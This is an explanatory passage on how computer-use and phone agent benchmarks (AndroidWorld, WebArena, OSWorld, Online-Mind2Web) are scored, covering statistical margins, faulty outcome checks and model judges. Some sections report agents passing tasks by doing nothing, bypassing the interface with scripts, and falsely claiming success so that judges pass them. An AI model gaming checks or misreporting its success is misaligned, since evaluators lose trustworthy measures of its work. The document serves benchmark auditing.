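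Rawles and colleagues wrote this set-up, checking and clean-up code for every kind of task. The work this takes has led some other researchers back to recordings. Their agent, M3A, scored 30.6% with GPT-4 Turbo and a text outline of the screen, and 25.4% when it also received screenshots. SeeAct, the web agent described earlier, scored 15.5% after they adapted it for phones. Two software engineers, with one attempt at each task, scored 80.0%.

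### How much AndroidWorld scores vary

The 30.6% came from one seed. Rawles and colleagues also ran M3A with three other seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. A run on a different emulated phone with an older version of Android gave 28.4%, within the same range.

To find the source of this variation, AndroidWorld ran M3A on five tasks, 20 times each with the same values and 20 times each with new values in every run. The agent always failed to add an expense or edit a note with the fixed values, but succeeded at both fairly often when the values changed. The difference was statistically significant for these two tasks.

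Part of this comes from the expense app, which shows categories in a row that scrolls sideways. The agent could finish the task when the randomly chosen category was "Housing", which is visible immediately, but it never worked out how to scroll to "Food". Editing a note was also easier for some values than for others, because adding a line at the top takes fewer operations than selecting all the text and replacing it.

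A benchmark with one fixed version of the expense task could therefore make M3A look either completely unable to add expenses or reliably able to, depending on the category its designer picked. More attempts at that version wouldn't fix this. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from zero to about 16%, but it applies only to that version of the task.

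Results also varied between runs with identical values, even though Rawles and colleagues had set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely output each time. Small differences must still have arisen between runs, and on a working phone one different tap can change every later screen.

The random values cover only some of the ways in which phones differ. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, points out that AndroidWorld doesn't systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps. The review also notes that no automatic procedure confirms beforehand that every random version of a task is feasible and not trivially easy.

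### The margin of error

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of completing any task of a certain sort, and a benchmark gives it *n* independent tasks. The 95% margin of error on its score is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 3.4 for WebArena's 812. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

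The three M3A runs fit this formula. At a success rate of 29%, it predicts a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs, and the actual figure for the three scores is 3.7. So an agent's AndroidWorld score can rise or fall by several points even if the agent hasn't changed. Several of the gains in the previous section, such as the four extra tasks from a weaker penalty on mismatches, are about this size.

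For WebArena, 3.4 points is too optimistic, because tasks from the same template aren't independent. If each template has *k* tasks and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

WebArena has about 3.4 tasks per template. If the correlation between results within a template (ρ) is 0.5, the margin of error rises to about 5 points. If all the tasks in a template succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would in effect have 241 tasks and a margin of about 6 points. GPT-4's results were less uniform than that. It completed every task in only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined for consistency.

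Running the same tasks again removes only some of the uncertainty. An agent that always completes the same 58 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and always fails the rest would score exactly 50% in every run, but it could easily score 43% or 57% on another 116 tasks of the same general sort. Repeated runs measure how consistent the agent is on these tasks, but finding out how well it would do on others requires testing it on more tasks.

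If two agents each score about 50% on separate sets of 116 tasks, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than the margin on either score. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this margin, because tasks that both complete or both fail no longer add noise. Suppose the agents get the same result on 96 of the 116 tasks, the first alone completes 14, and the second alone completes six. The first agent leads by 6.9 points with a margin of about 7.5, so its lead might still be due to chance. Readers can do this calculation only if the researchers publish each agent's result on every task, not just the averages.

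### What the final state leaves out

A check that looks only at the basket misses changes elsewhere in the shop. An agent that puts the right kettle in the basket still passes if it also changes the customer's delivery address. It also passes if it first buys a red kettle by pressing "buy now" and then puts the blue one in the basket, because the shop stores completed orders separately. The text-message check, as Rawles and colleagues describe it, looks for the requested message, so an agent that also sent the message to a stranger would pass.

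A designer can close such gaps by comparing the whole database before and after the attempt and permitting only the expected changes. But ordinary use also changes the database, for example by updating a list of recently viewed products, so the designer has to decide which changes are harmless. A check that forbids harmless changes will fail correct attempts. In AndroidWorld, an agent may wrongly delete one of the distracting calendar events, but this affects the score only if the check also confirms that those events are still there.

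Checking only the outcome also ignores wasted effort. The nine-action route to the kettle earns the same mark as the four-action one, although a user would wait longer and pay more for it. Most benchmarks limit this only by stopping an agent after a set number of steps. WebArena allowed 30 in the original experiments and also stopped an agent that kept repeating itself. AndroidWorld limits each task to roughly twice the number of steps a person needs.

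These limits affect comparisons between papers. AndroidWorld allows 78 steps for merging three notes into one, which implies that a person takes nearly 40. Yang and colleagues stopped every AndroidWorld attempt at 20 steps, so their agents had almost no chance of completing this task, and their scores partly reflect how few steps the agents needed.

The final state also gives little information about how the agent did the task. One AndroidWorld task is to view a picture of a receipt in the Simple Gallery app, then copy the transactions into a file. Because the check examines the file, an agent that opened the picture in a different app would pass despite ignoring part of the instruction. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the task is to find the shortest walking route on a map, and a check based only on the places along the way would also accept a driving route.

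The final state can show whether an agent followed some instructions about how to do a task. For example, one AndroidWorld task is to fill in the details of a new contact without saving it, and the program can check this by reading the unsaved form on the screen. Checking other instructions requires a record of the attempt. Zhou and colleagues define WebArena's checks over all the states an agent passes through, so a designer could, for example, require a visit to a particular page. But each such requirement has to be part of the user's request, or the check will reject valid routes.

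### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld* (2024) extended outcome checks to desktop computers. It has 369 tasks on real operating systems, many of which involve moving between applications. Each task has a script that prepares the computer and another that examines the result. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents average about 30 steps. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

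Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks depend on Google Drive, which is outside the sandbox, and their set-up can fail because of changes in the computer's network address. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab therefore allows researchers either to configure these tasks by hand or to leave them out and run the other 361. An agent that completes 300 of those 361 tasks scores 83.1% if its developer leaves out the eight, but 81.3% if the developer includes them and they all fail for network reasons.

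OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In a typical task, the agent must file an expense claim, which requires finding the right receipt, tracing the payment in a bank account, and noticing an email that arrives midway and changes what it should do. The sandbox includes 31 websites, and for some tasks a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

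A single pass or fail result gives little information about an attempt this long, so the benchmark has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The scoring program tests all of them against the final state, in no fixed order, so the agent can still choose its own route. Programs do most of the scoring. Language models judge things like whether an edited image looks right, and their judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. The benchmark reports a partial score, which gives credit for individual checkpoints, and a strict score, which is the share of tasks with every checkpoint met.

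### Scores in late 2026

Agents now exceed OSWorld's human reference score of 72.4%. According to Future Humanism (2026), a technology site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to do so, scoring 75% on OSWorld-Verified in March. In mid-2026, R&D World (2026) collected developer-reported scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% in the official results, and the leading entry, a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, had scored 90.2%. Claude Fable 5's standard deviation is listed as 0.0 only because its score comes from a single run. With 361 tasks and a success rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so OSWorld can no longer reliably separate the best models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) evaluates similar work more strictly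 and leaves more room for improvement. It reports 75.7% for Claude Opus 5 when judges score its progress through subgoals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

Agents also score much higher on WebArena and AndroidWorld now than in the first results. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reports scores between 60.76% and 97.4% for agents released in 2024 and 2025 across OSWorld, WebArena, AndroidWorld and WebVoyager, a test on live websites. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, AndroidWorld has reached a "saturation point" for specialised agents on simpler single-app tasks. The AndroidWorld scores in the previous section, none above 52%, come mostly from small models and so don't represent the best agents.

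OSWorld 2.0 was at first much harder than OSWorld-Verified. In its original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had completed more than 83% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. The researchers found that agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They rarely had trouble clicking or typing.

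Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results, had these among its entries in late November 2026:

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with changes to tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI, on part of the benchmark |
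| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's researchers |

The ranking depends on the score. Simular Sai beats Muse Spark 1.3 by six points on the partial score but trails it by almost four on the strict one. An agent that meets 26 of a task's 27 checkpoints gets most of the partial credit and none of the strict credit, so the partial score favours agents that nearly finish many tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the strict score in its chart. With 108 tasks, though, a four-point gap is about four tasks, well within the margin of error.

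Agents have also become faster in some cases. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the new model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Both results are for the benchmark's "offline subset", where agents still act on working software despite the name.

The rise in the best strict score from 20.6% to 41.7% is too large to be chance, but the two scores come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab's August release changed some tasks and their grading, and Anthropic made further changes for Claude Fable 5.1. Tabbit, a site that summarises AI releases, reproduces Anthropic's comparison table, which gives partial scores of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 72.9% for Claude Fable 5. Steel.dev lists the same two models at 70.6% and 66.1%. If Anthropic retested the older models under the new conditions, those conditions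 added about five to seven points. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's table, but mixing the two sources would increase that lead to 7.3 points.

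## When outcome checks are wrong

Like a single recorded path, an outcome check can reject correct work, because its author may foresee only some of the correct end states. It can also accept incorrect ones.

### Correct results that fail

One AndroidWorld task is to set the phone's screen to maximum brightness. Android stores brightness as a number up to 255, and the check requires exactly 255. *ScopeAct* (2026), which presents a phone agent, points out that the settings screen shows 100% for every value from 249 to 255. An agent that stops when it sees 100% can therefore fail. Another task asks for an audio recording under a filename that already ends in `.m4a`. The check adds `.m4a` again, so it looks for a file ending in `.m4a.m4a`, which no reasonable attempt would create.

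The wording of an answer causes similar trouble. A WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60-kilometre drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, part of the documentation for a corrected version of the benchmark, quotes an agent that gave an airport's name, street, town, county, state, postcode and country. The task didn't specify which of these to include, so a text comparison could fail a perfectly good address. (This agent also left out one of the two airports, so it deserved to fail anyway.)

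A check can also reject a final page that is as good as the expected one. In its 2025 review of OSWorld, Epoch AI describes a task to show the rental cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The check also requires pickup and drop-off times of noon, which the user never mentioned. Another task asks for the "medium price" in a table. The stored answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27.

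Checks that depend on live websites can go out of date. For a task to find the cheapest hotel in New York, OSWorld's check looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page. If TripAdvisor changes the layout, the check marks every attempt as a failure, including correct ones.

### Wrong results that pass

A WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answered 45 minutes on foot and 8 by car, which add up to 53. The language model that marks this task accepted the answer. WebArena's researchers had tested this kind of marking on durations written in various formats, but here the model also had to add two durations.

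A simpler weakness of phrase matching is that it can ignore negation. A check for the words "in stock" passes the answer "The blue kettle is not in stock". Zhu and colleagues found this problem in WebArena's phrase checks.

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. On WebArena's impossible tasks, the grading model accepts an empty reply as well as "N/A". Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent can pass 4.4% of the benchmark, which matches the share of tasks that are impossible (36 of 812). This score is almost a third of the best agent's in the original experiments.

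Desktop checks can be loose too. One OSWorld task opens a spreadsheet at 260% zoom, and the user complains that the cells are too big to click. The check only tests whether the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

### Auditing and repairing WebArena

To find such faults systematically, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist requires task validity, which means that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It also requires outcome validity, which means that an attempt should pass if and only if it completed the task. The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and ran experiments to measure the faults they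 found. Seven of the ten violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. The researchers estimate that WebArena's phrase matching and model-based marking overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

To repair the benchmark, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues reviewed all 812 tasks for *WebArena Verified* (2025), clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the phrase matching. An agent now fills in separate fields for the kind of operation, whether it succeeded, and any data it found. The airport task now asks for each airport's name, state and postcode. A program marks the answers without a language model, converting values to a standard format before comparing them so that "Jan" matches "January".

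The field where the agent reports what kind of operation it performed removes one source of false passes. Suppose a task asks for a figure from a report, and the agent opens the right page but never reads the figure. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the original benchmark could pass this attempt because it checked only the page. The new version also requires the agent to state that it retrieved data. An agent that runs out of steps with the right page open no longer passes either, because it hasn't reported success.

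The changes reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested. The agent's score did not necessarily rise by 11 points, because the new checks also reject some attempts that used to pass. Scores on the benchmark's "Hard" subset also need careful interpretation, because the original paper describes 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the page for the released software, lists 258.

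The original style of check still affects results for recent models. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena and reviewed every attempt that the checking program marked as a failure. They changed a failure to a success only if the website's state, the screenshots or the final answer supported the change, and didn't accept the agent's own claim to have finished as sufficient evidence. The agent kept structured notes in all four set-ups, and in two it also received written guidance on how to do the tasks.

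| Set-up | Passed by the program | Successful after review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| Notes and guidance, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| Notes and guidance, 25 steps | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

Assuming every attempt it passed was a real success, the program wrongly failed between 16% and 25% of the correct attempts. These errors also distorted comparisons between set-ups. By the program's marks, the agent without guidance had six fewer successes with a 25-step limit than with a 15-step limit, but the review reduced that difference to one. Each set-up had only one attempt per task, so differences this small could be due to chance.

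The reviewers looked only at runs scored as failures, so they couldn't find false passes. The estimate by Zhu and colleagues covers only how much scores are overstated, so neither source gives the net error in a WebArena score.

### OSWorld after 300 repairs

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it in April 2024, but outside groups still reported about 300 problems. About ten people worked for roughly two months to fix them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes this work, concludes that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

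Many of the problems came from correct outcomes that nobody had foreseen. One task is to join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second file's header row, so any reasonable treatment should pass. Another is to apply double line spacing to the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the blank line between them, while selecting them separately doesn't, and both results are correct. In a third case, the designers had labelled changing the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible, but an agent found an extension that could do it.

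The team mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. When a task had several correct end states, the team added them to the accepted solutions. It also allowed small differences in colour and formatting, and replaced some checks of a web page's code with checks of its URL.

In the same month, Zhu and colleagues reported that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They say this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points in that section. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the score could fall that much only if UI-TARS would otherwise have completed all 13 tasks. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the loss would be at most 3.5 points.

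The repairs didn't remove every error. Epoch AI later had one reviewer examine all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive and a second check a random sample. They judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors and that about 10% relied on live data from the internet. XLANG Lab had also changed another 10% of the instructions since July, so an agent's score can rise because someone fixed a task.

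The leading agents scored between 86% and 90% on OSWorld-Verified in August 2026, so faulty tasks may account for many of their remaining failures. The 10% can't simply be added to their scores, because some of the faults, such as the loose zoom check, help agents, and later repairs may have fixed others.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a task is faulty. One instruction is to "align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's reviewers found this ambiguous, while the other thought it more clearly referred to the text.

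### Faulty and tedious tasks in AndroidWorld

*MAPLE* (2026), which presents a phone agent that stores lessons from earlier attempts, lists 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks as flawed. Four of these have faulty checks or instructions. For example, the check for one task requires line breaks at the end of a note, and the instructions for another sometimes call for deleting recipes with an ingredient that isn't in the app. In three more tasks, the software tends to freeze.

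The other six require so many taps that agents run out of steps. To find the length of a playlist, for instance, an agent has to open every song and add up the durations. These tasks are harder to call faulty, because the request is clear and the check could be correct, even if the step limit is too low.

Leaving out all 13 tasks raises the scores considerably:

| Agent | All 116 tasks | Remaining 103 tasks | Implied successes on the 13 |
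|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 82.5% | 0 |
| MAPLE | 76.7% | 84.5% | 2 |
| K² | 76.7% | 86.4% | 0 |

The exclusions also break a tie between MAPLE and K², an agent with additional training for phone tasks. The percentages imply that MAPLE completed two of the tasks its own developers listed as flawed, so it loses two successes when those tasks are excluded.

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that agents can pass all of these tasks. It reports a score of 100% on AndroidWorld with the official checks unchanged. It also attributes only six of about 105 failures by a baseline agent to the environment or the checks. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the checks are right. The developers used AndroidWorld while building their system, so they may have adapted the system to the checks' peculiarities.

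*ScopeAct* comes closest to measuring the effect of the checks alone. It corrected the checks for five kinds of task and counted an attempt as successful if it satisfied either the official or the corrected version. This added between 0 and 12 successes to each agent's 348 results, raising success rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. The ScopeAct agent gained six successes and Minitap gained 12, so the faulty checks had lowered Minitap's success rate by about 1.7 points more.

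### Agents that bypass the interface

Checking only the outcome also lets an agent avoid clicking altogether. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of code.

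There is a good case for accepting a spreadsheet that the agent completed from the terminal instead of through the menus. The user asked for a completed spreadsheet and got one. Failing the agent for not using the menus would repeat the mistake of single-path scoring. Terminals are also part of using a computer, and some OSWorld tasks explicitly ask for one.

The objection is that the score is then less informative about what many readers think it measures. An agent that handles 45% of the tasks largely through code may be poor at reading screens and clicking accurately, and would struggle with software it can't control by typing commands. On OSWorld's official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than those limited to the interface, so a rise in the score could come from better programming.

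Whether the script should count as a success depends on how the score will be used. It should count for a company that wants its spreadsheets filled in, but not for a researcher studying how well models operate an unfamiliar screen. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard shows that it partly separates these uses by listing models without "coding-action channels" in their own category. The separation may be incomplete, because Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets, and some models without a code tool download such packages too.

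Benchmark designers can also specify in the request how the agent must do the task. XLANG Lab added phrases such as "using only built-in features" to some OSWorld tasks. This is fair to the agent, since a user could reasonably ask for it, but whether the agent complied is often hard to check from the final state.

WebArena Verified has the opposite problem. It checks whether an agent changed a website by looking for a particular browser request in the recorded network traffic. Different routes through the menus all pass if they end in that request. But an agent that makes the change through the site's API can fail despite producing the right final state, because it may not send that request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, an agent that works this way. The study kept WebArena Verified's corrected instructions but used WebArena's original checks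 of answers and website contents, which left 581 tasks for comparing Baya with an agent that used a browser.

### Comparison with the errors of static tests

Let *f* be the share of correct attempts that a check fails, and *g* the share of wrong attempts that it passes. An agent with a true success rate of *J* then has an expected score of

*S* = (1 − *f*) · *J* + *g* · (1 − *J*).

Suppose a check fails 10% of correct runs (*f*) and passes 5% of incorrect ones (*g*). An agent that completes 20% of tasks then scores 22%, which is slightly too high, while one that completes 90% scores 81.5%, which is too low. False failures matter more as agents improve, and an agent that never made a mistake would score only 90%.

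If *f* and *g* are the same for both agents and add up to less than 1, the better agent still gets the higher expected score. In this example, the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 59.5. The order can change only if the check's error rates differ between agents, as they did for ScopeAct and Minitap on AndroidWorld.

A strict static test has a much larger *f*. In the earlier example with eight-step tasks, it marks about 97% of agent A's successes as failures. An outcome check can go wrong in several ways, but it gives one verdict on the whole task, and its errors don't multiply with each step.

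The measured errors differ in size too:

| Test | What researchers compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Program's marks and human review of failures (Gan and colleagues) | 5.5 to 8.5 points |
| AndroidWorld | Official checks and five corrected ones (*ScopeAct*) | 0 to 3.4 points |
| Android in the Wild, single steps | Matching actions and all acceptable actions (*CoCo-Agent*) | Up to 12.8 points |
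| Mind2Web, whole tasks | Strict static score and live success for SeeAct (Zheng and colleagues) | About 34 points |

The last difference partly reflects SeeAct's ability to recover from mistakes on a live website, and some of the tasks had changed. It is still about four times the largest error that Gan and colleagues found. For single steps, the static error is closer in size to the errors in outcome checks.

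Outcome checks are also easier to repair. A reviewer can read a failed attempt, look at the final state and decide whether the user would be satisfied. Correcting the check then fixes the scoring for every later agent that reaches the same final state, whatever route it took. WebArena Verified also stores each agent's answer and network traffic, so researchers can rescore old attempts without rerunning them.

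A reviewer of a static test has to judge every mismatch at every step, often without seeing where the agent's action would have led. Adding the category menu to the accepted actions on the shop's home page corrects the mark for that step, but the recording still has no screen showing all the kettles. *OpenMobile* (2026), which describes a method for training phone agents, leaves static tests out of its evaluation because they contain label errors and can't measure recovery from mistakes.

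False passes are harder to find than false failures, because developers have more reason to investigate an attempt that failed. Zhu and colleagues suggest running trivial agents as an easy way to find false passes. An agent that does nothing, or one that returns everything on the page, should score zero, so any task it passes needs a better check.

Outcome checks that depend on live websites need more upkeep than recordings. Some of OSWorld's checks for web tasks broke within 15 months of its release.

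## Testing on live websites with human and model judges

Some researchers test agents on live websites, despite the upkeep, because a sandbox can hold copies of only a few sites and recordings go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference trajectory. A static test can still run these tasks on the saved pages, but it then measures how well an agent operates an old version of the website.

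On a live site, researchers can't check the site's database to see, for example, what is in a shopping basket, so a person or a language model usually has to judge from a record of the attempt whether it succeeded.

### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and rewrote another 24. They took 34 more from Mind2Web-Live, a smaller live benchmark, and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They left out ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked, and sites that block agents with CAPTCHAs. One task is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a used-car site, and another is to make a meme with a frog in the background.

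The researchers tested six agents. At least two people judged each attempt from the task, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of these was SeeAct, an agent from early 2024.

With 300 tasks, the margin of error at these scores is about five points, so the test can't rank the four weaker agents. It does suggest that two newer systems, Browser Use and Agent-E, were no better than SeeAct. All three used GPT-4o in this test, so it mainly compares the software around the model.

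The average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy tasks, which take a person up to five steps, to medium ones, which take six to ten, and by another 15.4 points on hard tasks, which take 11 or more. Over half of Operator's failures involved filters or sorting. For example, when asked for used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012.

Operator also explored a lot, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. In one attempt, it chose a blue blazer instead of a black one, then noticed and corrected the mistake. The human judges could give credit for this.

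### The search-only agent

The developers of Operator and Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark that covers 15 websites. A language model generated many of the benchmark's tasks from modified Mind2Web examples.

To find out how much website navigation these tasks require, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. They tested it on 100 tasks from each benchmark, and human judges found that it completed 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it completed nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

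The search-only agent's approach is legitimate, since a user who wants a fact from a website is usually happy to get it through Google. But it avoids the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, as does editing OSWorld spreadsheets from the terminal. About half of the WebVoyager tasks are therefore poor tests of whether an agent can navigate a website.

Xue and colleagues started each Online-Mind2Web attempt on a given site and told the agents not to use Google. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark's official leaderboard, also asks developers to start on the given site, because a different website could make the same task easier or harder. These restrictions exclude some routes that would satisfy a user, but they make the score a better measure of navigation.

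WebVoyager's high scores come partly from easy tasks and partly from its model judge, which passed many failed attempts, often because it relied on an agent's false report of success.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Human review is slow, so Xue and colleagues also developed a model judge named WebJudge. It has three stages, which for the kettle task would look like this:

1. **Requirements.** A language model reads the task and lists its key points: the product is a kettle, it is blue, it is the cheapest, and it is in the basket.
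2. **Screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher. The sorted list and the basket would probably stay, while a visit to the returns policy would drop out.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents sometimes make things up, which could mislead the judge. In one attempt, Browser Use reported cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but the cars it listed were in Wisconsin and California. But because the answer is ignored, an agent can open the right page, give the user the wrong figure and still pass.

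WebJudge's instructions also restrict how an agent can complete a task. Words like "cheapest" in a task "must go through the sort function", so an agent that finds the cheapest kettle by reading down the list can fail, unless the page already shows every available item. Another rule rejects a search that puts all the requirements in the search box instead of using filters. The demonstrator in the kettle example typed "blue" into the search box, so a strict judge might reject even the reference trajectory.

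These rules help WebJudge check results from screenshots. A screenshot of ten kettles can't show whether there is a cheaper one on the next page unless the list is sorted by price. WebJudge accepts far more routes than a recording does, but it favours those that leave visible evidence. Some of its rules are stricter than they need to be for this purpose. If the task asks for cars from before 2015, a filter set to 2000–2014 counts as a failure, even if the site has no older cars.

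### How the judge's errors change a score

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of attempts, averaged over the six agents, and WebVoyager's judge agreed on 78.7%. Combining a judge's agreement rate with the success rates measured by the judge and by humans shows whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, which the agreement rate alone doesn't.

People passed 92 of SeeAct's 300 attempts, and WebJudge passed 90. They agreed on 85.3% of the attempts, which leaves 44 disagreements. If *x* is the number of false passes and *y* the number of false failures, then

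*x* + *y* = 44 and *y* − *x* = 2,

so WebJudge made 21 false passes and 23 false failures. The same calculation works for the two strongest agents:

| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by WebJudge | Correct attempts failed | Wrong attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 92 (30.7%) | 90 (30.0%) | 23 of 92 (25%) | 21 of 208 (10%) |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 169 (56.3%) | 142 (47.3%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 13 of 131 (10%) |
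| Operator | 184 (61.3%) | 175 (58.3%) | 29 of 184 (16%) | 20 of 116 (17%) |

WebJudge's error rates were almost the same for SeeAct and Claude, but its score was nearly right for SeeAct and nine points too low for Claude. The formula for outcome checks explains the difference. With a false-failure rate of 25% and a false-pass rate of 10%, an agent whose true success rate is *J* has an expected score of

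*S* = 0.75 · *J* + 0.10 · (1 − *J*).

WebJudge's two kinds of error cancel out when an agent's true success rate is about 29%. Four of the six agents in the study were close to this rate, which helps explain why WebJudge's scores were off by only 3.8 points on average. But an agent that completed 97% of the tasks would score only about 73%.

The human and WebJudge scores for later agents in Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) mostly fit this pattern. Yutori's agent, Navigator n1, scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge, close to the 61% the formula predicts. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% and 57.3%, and the formula predicts 55%. Claude 4.5 is an exception, with 55.0% from human judges and 59.3% from WebJudge, but those scores come from separate tests by Google and Yutori.

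WebJudge also scored Operator more leniently than Claude, which widened Operator's lead from 5 points to 11. A developer relying on it would have chosen the same agent but overestimated its lead.

### AgentRewardBench and the standard for success

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection for testing judges, has expert verdicts on 1,302 attempts by agents based on four models. The attempts come from WebArena and four other web benchmarks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model judge in the original study had a precision above 70%. Precision is the share of a judge's passes that are correct, so at least three in ten of each judge's passes were wrong.

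Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same attempts and compared it with the benchmarks' own checking programs:

| Judge | Passes that experts accepted | Expert-approved attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% |

WebJudge's strictness depended on the model it used. On the WebArena tasks, experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 55.1%. WebJudge gave it 52.6% with GPT-4o and 33.3% with o4-mini, and WebArena's programs gave it 30.8%. The OSU NLP Group recommends o4-mini because it came closest to human verdicts on Online-Mind2Web, but GPT-4o came closer to the experts' success rate on these WebArena attempts.

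Experts can also disagree with one another. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had judged successful, and they rejected eight. Under their stricter standard, an attempt fails if, for example, the agent buys the right product but adds a warranty the user didn't request.

### Judges from 2026

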